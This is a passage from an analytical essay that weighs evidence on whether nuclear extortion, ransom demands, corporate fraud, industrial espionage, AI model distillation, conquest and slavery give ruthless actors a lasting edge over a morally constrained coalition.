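Kroenig, Hans Noel and Miriam Krieger reanalyzed Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014). Since 1945, 10 of 49 threats by nuclear states have succeeded (20%), compared with 16 of 69 by other states (23%). Most of the gap in the original figures therefore comes from the 92 threats made before nuclear weapons existed.

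They also found that nuclear states made a compellent threat about once in every 1,000 opportunities, and other states about once in 16,000. Nuclear states had one success per 5,000 opportunities, compared with one per 69,000 for other states. A ruthless rival's total gain depends on how many threats it makes as well as how often they succeed.

The weapons may not explain much of this difference. Most nuclear states are powerful countries that get into disputes in many places, and would probably make more threats than small states even without nuclear weapons. Kroenig, Noel and Krieger reply that the same countries behave differently depending on their opponent, since none of the 49 threats was against a state with a larger arsenal. But 42 of the 49 were against states with no nuclear weapons, many of which were weak enough for a great power to bully with conventional forces.

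The bigger problem is that hardly any of these threats were nuclear. The data include demands from countries that own nuclear weapons even if nobody mentioned the weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) counted only cases in which a state demanded a change and explicitly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon. They found ten such threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded.

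The three successes are weak evidence that nuclear extortion works. Japan surrendered in 1945, but the United States had already destroyed two of its cities and was winning the war without nuclear weapons. In Cuba, both sides gained something. In 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union put its missile forces in the Far East on alert, and a writer with links to the KGB declared in a London newspaper that Soviet weapons were aimed at China's nuclear facilities. This helped push China into negotiations, a fairly small gain for threatening a nuclear strike. In the same year, President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam for concessions. According to *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026), neither government appeared affected.

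Three successes in ten cases are too few to establish a general success rate, and Downes and Glaser think the rate would mislead anyway. Governments that expect to lose a nuclear confrontation usually give in or stay out before it starts. Those that remain are committed and well matched, so the size of their arsenals no longer predicts who wins. Arsenal size matters more when the threat comes as a surprise, as it did for Japan, because the target could not have planned for it. If they are right, a coalition should worry more about a weapon it does not know about than about one it has been planning for.

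Governments may also concede so early that researchers have no threat to record. Researchers would then underestimate how much nuclear weapons gain for their owners, and there is no obvious way to correct for this. Decision-makers' recollections offer some evidence in the other direction. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) re-examines four crises that advocates of larger arsenals often cite, including Cuba and the Sino-Soviet conflict, and concludes from declassified records that the leaders responsible did not feel that superiority gave them leverage.

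### Russia's threats over Ukraine

Russia has tried nuclear intimidation on a larger scale than anyone since the Cold War. Voice of America, the US government broadcaster, counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich thinks few of them deserved to be taken seriously. Most alluded to the horrors of nuclear war or were gestures that didn't change the readiness of Russia's forces. The main exception came in late September and early October 2022, when Ukrainian troops were advancing and public and secret evidence suggested that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of a short-range nuclear weapon.

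Russia wanted to keep Western armies out of the war and to make Western governments stop arming Ukraine. The first aim required those governments to refrain from something, while the second required them to give something up, and the results differ accordingly.

No NATO country sent its army to fight Russia. Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, counts this as a success for Russian deterrence, but adds that the United States had already said it would not intervene. It is therefore unclear how much Russia's threats contributed, though they probably made it harder for anyone to reconsider.

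On 26 February 2022, Western governments decided to freeze Russian assets and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. The next day, President Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on a special combat footing. The sanctions went ahead, and weapons deliveries to Ukraine slowed but did not stop.

Later warnings had a similar effect. In September 2022, Russia's foreign ministry called the supply of long-range weapons a "red line", and Ukraine first fired American long-range ATACMS missiles about a year later. In January 2023, former president Dmitry Medvedev said that a nuclear power's defeat in a conventional war could trigger a nuclear one, but within a week Germany agreed to send tanks. In July 2023, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov described F-16 fighter jets as a threat "in the nuclear sphere", but Ukraine had them by August 2024.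 Fear of escalation doesn't explain all of the delay, since pilots needed training and stocks were limited.

*Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, describes how Russia's nuclear threats lost their effect. They worked at first because they were vague, and nobody in the West could rule out uncontrolled escalation. But ICDS calls ambiguity "a wasting asset". Ukraine struck targets in Crimea and in Russia itself without provoking the response that earlier warnings had implied. By 2024, Western governments were sending more advanced weapons and relaxing the limits on their use.

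Russia tried to restore the credibility of its nuclear threats by adopting a doctrine in November 2024 that lowered the threshold for using nuclear weapons, and by firing the Oreshnik, a new missile that can carry nuclear warheads, at Ukraine. The doctrine did not end Western support for Ukraine. In 2025, President Trump delayed major weapons deliveries and sanctions for nine months, according to *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, and then imposed his first major sanctions on Russia in October. He seems to have been hoping for a peace deal, so the delay is only weak evidence that nuclear threats still worked.

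Most analysts now agree that Russia's nuclear threats delayed Western military aid to Ukraine. Blank (2025), in *Vladimir Putin's endless nuclear threats are a sign of Russian weakness*, says they slowed the aid but never stopped it. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* reports that many Western countries drew "red lines" for themselves, which Russia could then exploit. RealClearDefense (2026) argues that the threats achieved their goal early in the war, when leaders in Washington and Europe held back support. Nobody has measured how much of the delay the threats caused.

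An army that buys time can turn it into a lasting advantage. Russian troops spent the winter of 2022–23 fortifying southern Ukraine while Western governments argued about tanks. The fortifications were still in place when the tanks arrived, and Ukraine's counteroffensive that summer largely failed.

There is fairly good evidence that nuclear threats help a state keep what it has, and much weaker evidence that they win new territory or concessions. But the difference between keeping and gaining is less clear when what a state has may include what its army took last month. Russia's soldiers seized the land, and its nuclear weapons helped keep stronger armies from taking it back. Perkovich mentions a related worry, which strategists call the stability-instability paradox, that states may feel safer starting small wars if nuclear weapons make a large one too dangerous.

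A constrained coalition loses little by refusing to make demands backed by nuclear threats, because such demands seldom succeed. It would lose much more by giving up deterrence as well. Whether it may threaten nuclear retaliation is a separate ethical dispute.

### Extortion in the laboratory

Researchers can use laboratory games to study how people respond to repeated exploitation, although the stakes are a few euros. Nuclear crises are too rare and too different from one another to show this.

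The usual game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In 2012, the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can force a lopsided relationship between the two scores, whatever the other player does.

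One of their extortion strategies guarantees that, in the long run, its user's gain above 1 point per round is three times the other player's. It cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round, 1/2 if only its user did, 7/26 if only the other player did, and zero if both defected.

If the other player always cooperates, the extortioner in the long run cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. Its average score is (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or 3.73, and the victim's is (7 × 3)/11, or 1.91. Any other way of playing by the victim lowers both scores or leaves them unchanged. If the victim always defects, each gets 1. A victim who cares only about points will therefore give in, even without an explicit threat.

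But resistance hurts the extortioner more than the victim. For every point the victim gives up by cooperating less, the extortioner loses three. Once the victim's average falls below 1.67, the extortioner earns less than the 3 points it could have earned from mutual cooperation. Extortioners also do badly against each other, because both end up defecting forever.

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the theory on people in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). Volunteers played 60 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning that they accepted a lower score than their partner whenever cooperation broke down.

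Every extortionate program finished ahead of the person it played against. But the generous programs earned more on average, because people cooperated with them more. Many people who faced an extortionate program withheld cooperation even though doing so cost them money.

An extortioner succeeds if it only wants to beat one particular victim. But in a larger population it falls behind pairs of players who cooperate with each other, so a coalition whose members trade generously among themselves can outgrow it. The extortioner overtakes the cooperators only if its victims give in almost completely.

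Sometimes they do. Zhijian Wang and colleagues ran longer games in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) and told people they were playing against a computer. Given enough rounds, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and over half earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The players had time to learn that resistance would not change the program's behaviour, and people may feel less need to punish a machine for being unfair.

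### Refusing to pay kidnappers

The players who resisted in 2014 did so one at a time and at their own expense. Some governments refuse ransom demands as a matter of policy. The United States and Britain have long said that they do not pay ransoms to terrorists, while several continental European governments have reportedly paid or let others pay. If refusal works, kidnappers should target citizens of the refusing countries less often.

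Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler found evidence that paying encourages kidnapping in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They sorted countries into three groups by how often they made concessions, and used a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift over time. Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. From 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

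In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), Brian Jenkins, who has studied terrorism at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, found little convincing evidence that it does. Besides money, kidnappers often want publicity or political leverage, and an American hostage is valuable for both. Many seize whichever foreigner is within reach. Jenkins put more weight on local conditions and on whether the authorities catch the kidnappers.

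These findings conflict less than the titles suggest. Brandt, George and Sandler ask whether successful kidnappings lead to more kidnappings, while Jenkins asks whether a country that refuses to pay protects its own citizens. Successful kidnappings can lead to more kidnappings even if refusing to pay doesn't protect a country's own citizens. A ransom from one government pays for weapons and recruits that threaten citizens of every country. A refusal benefits everyone a little, but the hostage whose government refused suffers most of the harm.

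Hostages are much less likely to be freed when their government refuses to pay ransom. The think tank New America reported in 2017 that jihadist groups had freed 81% of their European hostages but only 25% of their American ones. Like Jenkins, it found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

A coalition that includes most potential victims is better placed than a single country to deter kidnapping by refusing to pay ransoms. If only one country in twenty refuses, kidnappers can still expect to find a payer and may not choose their victims by nationality, but most kidnappings will lose money if nineteen refuse. Refusal could therefore work well for a coalition with 95% of the world's resources, even if it does little for the United States alone, provided that members keep their promise when their own citizens are held hostage. France, Germany,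 Italy and other members of the G8 promised in 2013 not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but reports of European payments continued.

### Refusing to pay ransomware gangs

Ransomware is a larger test case, with thousands of victims a year. Attackers break into a computer network, encrypt the files, and demand money for the key. Most now copy the files first and also threaten to publish them.

Victims now pay much less often. Coveware, which negotiates with attackers for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and only 23% in the third quarter of 2025. Total payments have fallen too, but by less. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency transactions, counted a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023, and between $800 million and $900 million in each of the next two years.

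Refusals to pay have reduced ransomware gangs' revenue but not the number of attacks. Gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2025 than in any earlier year. Refusal deters only attackers who lose something when a victim refuses, and ransomware gangs lose very little, because publishing stolen files is almost free and most gangs work from countries that will not arrest them. Even when only 23% of victims pay, extortion is profitable if an attack costs less than about a quarter of the typical ransom.

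Paying a ransom does not reliably end the extortion either. In 2024, the owner of Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims for much of the United States, paid a $22 million ransom. The gang's leaders disappeared with the money without paying the partner who had carried out the attack. A second gang then demanded another payment for the same data. As Schelling pointed out, a threat needs a believable promise to spare those who comply. Each time criminals break that promise, they give the next victim another reason to refuse.

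Several governments have tried to make victims refuse to pay, much as Schelling imagined for blackmail. North Carolina and Florida forbid their public agencies to pay ransoms. Dozens of governments in the US-led Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged in 2023 that their central institutions would not pay them. In July 2025, the British government announced that it would ban payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Other British victims would have to tell the government before paying. Australia has required larger businesses to report ransom payments since May 2025, but still lets them pay.

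All these bans leave most private companies free to pay. This limits their effect, because attackers find many targets by searching for vulnerable software and may not know or care what kind of organization runs it. A ban covering all victims would reduce attackers' profits further, but critics fear that it would bankrupt some victims and lead others to pay in secret.

A partial ban on ransom payments can harm people who had no say in it. In 2024, a gang broke into Florida's health department and demanded a ransom that state law did not allow it to pay. The department refused, and the gang published the medical records it had stolen. If the state had kept the gang out, it would not have had to choose between paying and letting patients' records be published.

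## Does fraud give a lasting lead over honest rivals?

Fraud works only while the victim doesn't know about it, whereas an extortionist has to tell the victim about the threat. People who refuse to commit fraud can therefore defend themselves by finding it and no longer dealing with whoever is behind it, which would not work against a doomsday device. How much this helps depends on how often they find the fraud and how much of the gain they can still undo.

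A company that overstates its profits can borrow more cheaply, sell its shares for more than they are worth, and use overpriced shares to buy other companies. Partners offer it better terms because they expect it to grow. It can also cut its prices and take customers from competitors that have to cover their real costs. After the fraud is exposed, lenders charge more, customers leave, and regulators may shut the company out of the market.

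### When fraud pays

Suppose a fraud gains G and has a probability p of being detected. If the fraud is detected, the fraudster loses trust worth T, which is all the future profit that depends on others being willing to deal with it. The fraud is profitable on average if G is greater than p × T. With a gain of 10 and trust worth 40, that is true if the chance of detection is below 25%.

This assumes that the fraudster keeps the gain after exposure. If it has to give the gain back, the fraud leaves it better off on average only when (1 − p) × G exceeds p × T, and the limit falls to 20%. The chance of detection also accumulates over time. At 10% a year, it reaches 27% after three years, which is too high for this fraud to leave the fraudster better off under either rule.

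Trust is worth a lot to a bank with loyal customers and almost nothing to a firm near bankruptcy. If T is below 10 in the example, the fraud is profitable even when exposure is certain. A trusted coalition would lose more than most from being caught in a lie, so it gives up less than it might seem by refusing to lie.

The coalition's size helps it against fraud, though not against a threat to destroy everything. If members with 99% of the world's resources all refuse to deal with a known cheat, the cheat can trade only with the other 1%, but it is hard to get every member to refuse.

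### What happens to companies that get caught

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 firms that American authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm, and regulators fined 47 of the firms. But the average firm lost 38% of its market value when news of its misreporting came out.

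To find out why, Karpoff and colleagues added up the abnormal falls in each firm's share price on the days news of its case appeared. They subtracted fines, court settlements, and an estimate of how much the false accounts had inflated the price. About two thirds of the loss remained, which they attribute to lost reputation. For every dollar of false value, shareholders lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which $2.71 came from lost reputation and most of the rest from legal penalties.

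The loss attributed to reputation is whatever remains after subtraction, so it also includes the cost of investigations and new controls, and probably the effect of some bad news about the business that investors learned at the same time. But about half the firms in the calculation failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so the full losses were probably larger than the share prices show.

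These figures cover only firms that got caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated how many fraudulent firms escape detection by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked for more scandals among them.

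The comparison counts only frauds that began before the scandal, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have prevented them. Suppose 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught cheating, compared with 1% of other companies. If both groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny detected at most a third of all frauds, because even the extra scrutiny may have missed some.

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is that 33% of corporate frauds are detected, with a margin of error from 24% to 45%. They conclude that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their cases are alleged frauds that companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent. The estimate also depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients, which earlier research on auditors supports. If they were more dishonest, the method overstates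 how much fraud stays hidden.

The two studies together give a rough test of whether fraud pays for shareholders. If each false dollar counts as a gain of $1, and shareholders lose that dollar plus another $3.08 when the fraud is exposed, fraud breaks even when the chance of detection is about 24.5%. At 33%, shareholders lose about 36 cents on average for each false dollar. This suggests that an honest firm loses nothing by refusing to commit fraud, but the result is uncertain because the break-even rate is just inside the margin of error for the 33% estimate, and the true detection rate may be lower still. Dyck and colleagues also use an earlier estimate that covering up fraud costs a company 11% of its equity value, even if nobody ever finds out.

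One large company in ten commits fraud even though it is a poor investment, partly because managers choose the fraud and shareholders bear most of the loss. A manager who owns little of the company can collect several years of bonuses from false profits. Lost trust therefore deters fraud less than the averages suggest.

### WorldCom and its honest competitors

Exposure can ruin a fraudster without undoing the harm to others. WorldCom was an American company that sold long-distance calls and ran much of the internet's backbone, the high-capacity lines that carry traffic between networks. *The Failure of Good Intentions* (Sidak, 2003) describes how two separate deceptions by WorldCom hurt its competitors. Sidak discloses that several telecommunications companies had hired him to analyse the case, so his account may favour them.

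The first deception was about demand. From 1996, WorldCom and its subsidiary UUNet claimed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. WorldCom's network carried about 37% of backbone traffic and other companies kept their figures secret, so competitors had good reason to believe the claim. At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year. A competitor planning three years ahead would expect almost 2,000 times as much traffic, compared with eight times if it doubled yearly. Companies spent about $90 billion on long-distance networks, and one consultancy concluded that WorldCom's forecasts had misdirected a significant part of it.

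WorldCom's second deception was to hide costs. It paid other companies to use their lines, and in 2001 it recorded about $3 billion of these fees as investment. This turned a pre-tax loss of $662 million into a reported profit of $2.4 billion. Competitors saw a company that charged low prices and still earned more than they did. Sprint's chief executive, William Esrey, later recalled, "We kept asking ourselves what we were doing wrong." An honest company in Sprint's position could either match WorldCom's prices and lose money or keep its own prices and lose customers. Cutting costs could not close the gap, because WorldCom's apparent advantage came from false accounting.

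Sidak adds that WorldCom bought $66.5 billion worth of other companies with its own inflated shares. The dates make this less convincing, because WorldCom had completed all but $7.5 billion of these purchases by September 1998, including the $40 billion purchase of the telephone company MCI, and the earliest accounts it had admitted falsifying were for 1999. The traffic claims were older and may have raised the share price, but it is hard to say by how much.

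WorldCom admitted to the false accounts in June 2002, and within a week its shares fell from 83 cents to 6 cents. Its rivals' shares fell too. Sidak compared the share prices of two competitors and six equipment makers with the prices expected from movements in the wider market, and calculated that the news destroyed $7.8 billion of their value. That estimate is uncertain because $5.3 billion of it comes from the equipment makers, whose combined fall was too small to distinguish from normal price fluctuations. It also measures only how investors reacted to the exposure, and leaves out the money that competitors had already wasted.

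WorldCom was part of a much larger collapse. Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, counted half a million lost jobs, 23 bankruptcies and about $2 trillion of lost market value in two years. WorldCom's share of the blame is disputable. Manhattan Institute's *Telecom undone* makes a case for blaming the Federal Communications Commission, the industry's regulator, for how it applied a 1996 law. Sidak also criticises the regulator, and notes that engineers had learned to send over a hundred channels down a fibre that once carried two. There would probably have been too much capacity even with honest forecasts.

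Honest companies could not recover the money they had spent on unnecessary cables, or the customers they had lost. They may also have had to pay more for capital, because investors who discover one company's false accounts tend to distrust other companies' accounts. WorldCom kept operating, and in December 2002, six months after its confession, it won a State Department contract reportedly worth up to $360 million over ten years. Karpoff and colleagues note that WorldCom's fine fell from $2.28 billion to $750 million.

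Sidak feared that bankruptcy would free WorldCom of its debts and let it undercut competitors that were still paying theirs. WorldCom did shed most of its debt and emerged in 2004 as MCI, but Verizon bought it two years later. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and the former chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, went to prison. The fraud therefore gave the people behind it no lasting advantage, although it did lasting damage to their competitors. When several sides compete, a fraud like this can shift influence to one that took no part in the lie and didn't believe it.

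### Spying as a substitute for research

Stolen knowledge is harder to recover than stolen money, because a thief who gets caught still has the knowledge. East Germany's foreign intelligence service collected industrial secrets from informants in the West for decades. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compares the flow of this information from 1970 to 1989 with the gap between the two Germanies in each industry's productivity, meaning its output from a given amount of labour and capital.

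One study estimates that without industrial espionage, East German productivity as a proportion of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. Earlier versions of the study put the effect closer to 10%, according to summaries by ITIF (2020), an American technology policy think tank, and the Barcelona School of Economics (*The benefits of industrial espionage*).

ITIF reports an estimated return on East Germany's spying of more than 500 times its cost. But it also reports that West German productivity was still 3.6 times East Germany's when the Cold War ended. East Germany was therefore at about 28% of the Western level, and would have been at about 24% without its spies, so two decades of successful theft closed roughly 4 points of a 76-point gap.

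Most of the benefit from East Germany's spying came from a few high-quality pieces of information, and it was greatest in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to the West. This makes sense, because a factory can do little with a stolen design if it lacks the machines and skilled workers to make the product. Countries that are furthest behind may therefore gain the least from spying.

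The effect of spying on East Germany's own research is less clear. ITIF (2022) describes espionage as a substitute for research, with lower costs but more risk and fewer breakthroughs. The savings could in principle have paid for more laboratories. But a government that can steal a design has less reason to fund people who might invent a better one, and if it stops funding them, it will depend on its spies for the next design too.

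A thief can copy only what already exists. If the leader's technology improves by 10% a year and the thief gets everything three years late, the thief stays at about 75% of the leader's level. It could still pull ahead in other ways, because stealing technology can cost less than developing it. If the leader spends 20 a year on research and the thief spends 5 on spying, the thief has 15 more each year to spend on factories or weapons.

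### Training on a rival's answers

Chinese AI companies now face a similar accusation over distillation, in which developers train a "student" AI model on answers from a stronger "teacher" model. The student can learn some of the teacher's skills at much lower cost.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to its use on restricted models through resellers that disguise customers and get around bans on users in China. They also say this distillation has greatly shortened development times and reduced costs.

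The advisory says that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither American model came out until later in 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates. The mistake is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, but it does not refute the general accusation.

China's government has given two rather different answers. The commerce ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique, said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. A foreign ministry spokesperson instead credited China's progress to self-reliance, but said she had not read the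 reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

Distillation is not illegal in itself, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. American officials told Chinese regulators in July that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments.

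"Distillation" covers several practices, and the differences between them matter to a constrained coalition. A developer that trains on its own model's answers, or on someone else's with permission, wrongs nobody, and the coalition can do the same. A developer that buys access openly and then ignores the terms breaks a contract. One that opens accounts under false identities, because the seller would otherwise refuse, deceives the seller, and only this practice belongs with fraud. If lawful distillation accounts for most of the Chinese companies' gains, the coalition loses very little by keeping to its moral constraints.

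Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the gains from either kind. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne also reports that distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

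Distillation can require little data. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. East Germany was also left waiting for breakthroughs elsewhere, although a distiller can get answers from a new model within days of its release.

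The agencies want American companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Altering answers is also a deception, and an innocent customer who looks suspicious would get worse answers without knowing why. Closing an account stops further copying but doesn't undo the training or delete answers the developer has already saved. An excluded developer mainly loses access to the next model, which could be a severe loss while models improve this quickly.

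### When exposure comes too late

A fraud's gains survive exposure when the fraudster has already turned them into assets or power that nobody can take back. Physical assets can still be lost. Ebbers used loans from WorldCom to buy a shipyard and the largest cattle ranch in Canada, and the company had to sell both after its bankruptcy. A court cannot reverse other gains, such as engineers' knowledge of a design or the closure of a competitor years earlier.

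Fraud is most dangerous when it wins power, because power can remove the fraudster's need for trust. In the earlier example, trust was worth 40 because the fraudster still depended on others being willing to deal with it. If the fraud gives it control of the courts, the army or a resource that everyone needs, the value of trust, T, may fall from 40 to 5. A gain of 10 would then exceed the loss of trust, even if everyone found out the next day.

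The relevant chance of detection is therefore the chance of catching the fraudster before it has secured its gains. If the chance of detection is 10% each year, a fraudster that needs three years has a 27% chance of being stopped in time, and one that needs a single year has a 10% chance. A coalition can lose to the faster fraudster even if it eventually exposes every fraud. It would do better to check large transfers of money or control before they become final, even if it leaves some smaller frauds undiscovered.

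## Does preying on people who cannot defend themselves make a power stronger?

Predation means taking labour, land or wealth by force from people whom no strong power protects. Unlike fraud, which fails when people find out, predation is usually public, and governments have often written it into law. The predator needs victims who cannot fight back and bystanders who will not intervene.

In the earlier example, a rival grew from one seventh of the coalition's strength to three sevenths by taking everything that unprotected people had. This assumes the rival can use what it takes as well as they did. If forced workers and seized factories produce only half as much for the rival as they did before, it reaches two sevenths. If guarding the victims uses as many resources as they produce, it gains nothing.

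### What conquerors took from industrial countries

Peter Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, found that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. He studied Germany's occupations of its neighbours in both world wars, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in the 1920s, Japan's empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. His finding contradicts liberal writers on war, who have long argued that conquering a modern economy no longer pays because a nationalist population will strike, hide its goods and sabotage its own factories.

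In his account, development makes people easier to exploit. A farmer can hide grain and live on it, but a city worker needs wages, coal and bread every week, and an army that controls the railways and banks can cut off all three. The occupier can jail organisers and feed people who cooperate. Most people have families to support, so they go back to work.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, which summarises research by three economists, reports that German-occupied France paid Germany 479 billion francs between 1940 and 1944, and that the payments reached the equivalent of 55.5% of French output in 1943. Germany took billions more in loot. French leaders paid more than the armistice required because they hoped for a good position in a Europe ruled by Hitler. The historian Alan Milward estimated that over the whole war, Germany's revenue from occupied countries equalled 40% of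 what it raised from its own taxpayers. France supplied 42% of this revenue, equivalent to about 17% of what Germany raised from its own taxpayers.

France had been a milder occupier when it sent troops into the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect unpaid reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for the French, and the German government supported them by printing money until it gave up in September. France could then collect more, but it left in 1925 under a settlement that Britain and the United States had promoted. Liberman found that conquest fails to pay when the occupier lacks the will to exploit it, plans to stay only briefly, cares more about strategy than revenue, or takes a place too poor to be worth exploiting. A constrained coalition would almost by definition lack the will, because even if it sent soldiers to collect coal, it would not starve the miners' families.

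Liberman considers it conservative to count a conquered country as worth half as much as a committed ally. By that estimate, the rival in the example reaches two sevenths of the coalition's strength, before subtracting what it spends and loses in the war. Conquest also makes enemies. Germany's attempt to conquer more countries brought it into war with the Soviet Union and the United States, which together could produce far more than it could extract from all of occupied Europe.

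The gains lasted no longer than the occupation. Germany held most of France for four years, and Japan held Korea for 35. Foreign armies ended both occupations, and local resistance played a much smaller part. The Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe for over four decades, but it profited less over time. After 1945 it stripped East Germany of factories and railway track, but by the 1970s it was selling its satellites oil below world prices. Liberman argues that a determined conqueror can maintain both control and economic performance over the long term. His evidence is stronger for control, because few of the occupiers he studied stayed long enough to show whether economic performance would last.

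### Whether killing civilians wins wars

An occupier that wants coal and taxes has some reason to keep people alive. Alexander Downes's *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* traces most targeting of civilians to two other situations. In long wars of attrition, states become desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, so they kill civilians to make the enemy give up. States that plan to annex territory kill civilians to empty the land.

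These motives make it misleading to count how often the brutal side wins. A desperate state usually faces an enemy it cannot easily beat, so it may lose however it fights. A state strong enough to annex its neighbour's land would probably have won without a massacre.

Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found a way around a similar problem in the Vietnam War. American planes mostly bombed places where the communist insurgency was already strong, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the bombing had caused the insurgency. But planners chose targets partly by a security grade for each hamlet, or small settlement, which a computer produced by rounding a more precise score. A hamlet scoring 2.49 was practically the same as one scoring 2.51, yet it received a worse grade. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just below a rounding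 threshold were substantially more likely to be bombed than hamlets just above it. Since chance decided which side these hamlets fell on, later differences between them were probably due to the bombing.

Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity. It also weakened local government and reduced participation in noncommunist civic groups. Dell and Querubin then compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army, on one side, relied on overwhelming firepower, while the Marines, on the other, tried harder to win villagers' support. The firepower strategy seems to have led to more attacks and more hostility towards the United States and the South Vietnamese government. This comparison is weaker than the one based on rounding, because neighbouring regions can differ in other ways.

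Dell and Querubin add that their results do not show whether winning people's support works better than staying out of the war. The results come from hamlets whose people could still choose to help the insurgents after the bombing, which they could not do if an army had removed them altogether.

Britain preyed on civilians in the Boer War of 1899–1902. It burned the farms that fed Boer guerrillas in southern Africa and moved their families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers, most of them children, died of hunger and disease. At least 14,000 Black Africans died in separate camps. When the Boer leaders surrendered, they gave the deaths of women and children as one of their reasons. Brutality worked there, but the conditions were unusual. The Boers were few, had no neighbour to supply them, and faced an empire that could send over 400,000 soldiers. Their defeat didn't keep them out of power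 for long. In 1910, the former Boer general Louis Botha became the first prime minister of a united South Africa, under a constitution that denied most Black people the vote.

The gains from predation have lasted longest where conquerors replaced the people who lived there. Settlers in North America and Australia, helped by epidemics, took land by force from Indigenous peoples, and the settlers' descendants still hold most of it. The land fed more settlers, who took more land, so the gains compounded for generations. No outside power reversed the conquest. This history should worry a coalition that expects every predator to provoke its own downfall.

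### Who gained from slavery

Slavery gave slaveholders a lifelong claim on the labour of enslaved people, and usually of their children. It made many slaveholders rich. Its effect on their countries' wealth is harder to establish, because slaveholders might have invested in places that were going to prosper anyway.

Heblich, Redding and Voth (2023), in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution*, used the weather at sea to separate the effect of slavery wealth from that of a district's suitability for industry. Bad weather on the Atlantic crossing killed more of the captives and so reduced the wealth that some British families built up from slavery, but it was unrelated to how suitable their home districts were for industry. Where better weather had led to greater slavery wealth, more people worked in manufacturing, fewer worked on farms, and there were more cotton mills. Heblich and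 colleagues estimate that slavery wealth raised Britain's total income by the equivalent of about a decade of growth, and local income by more than 40% in the places most involved in slavery.

By this estimate, Britain without slavery wealth would have been about as rich in 1833 as it actually was in 1823. A decade's lead is large, but it is a one-time gain unless the early start also made later growth faster. France, Spain and Portugal also had slave colonies, and none industrialised as early as Britain, so slavery was at most one of several causes.

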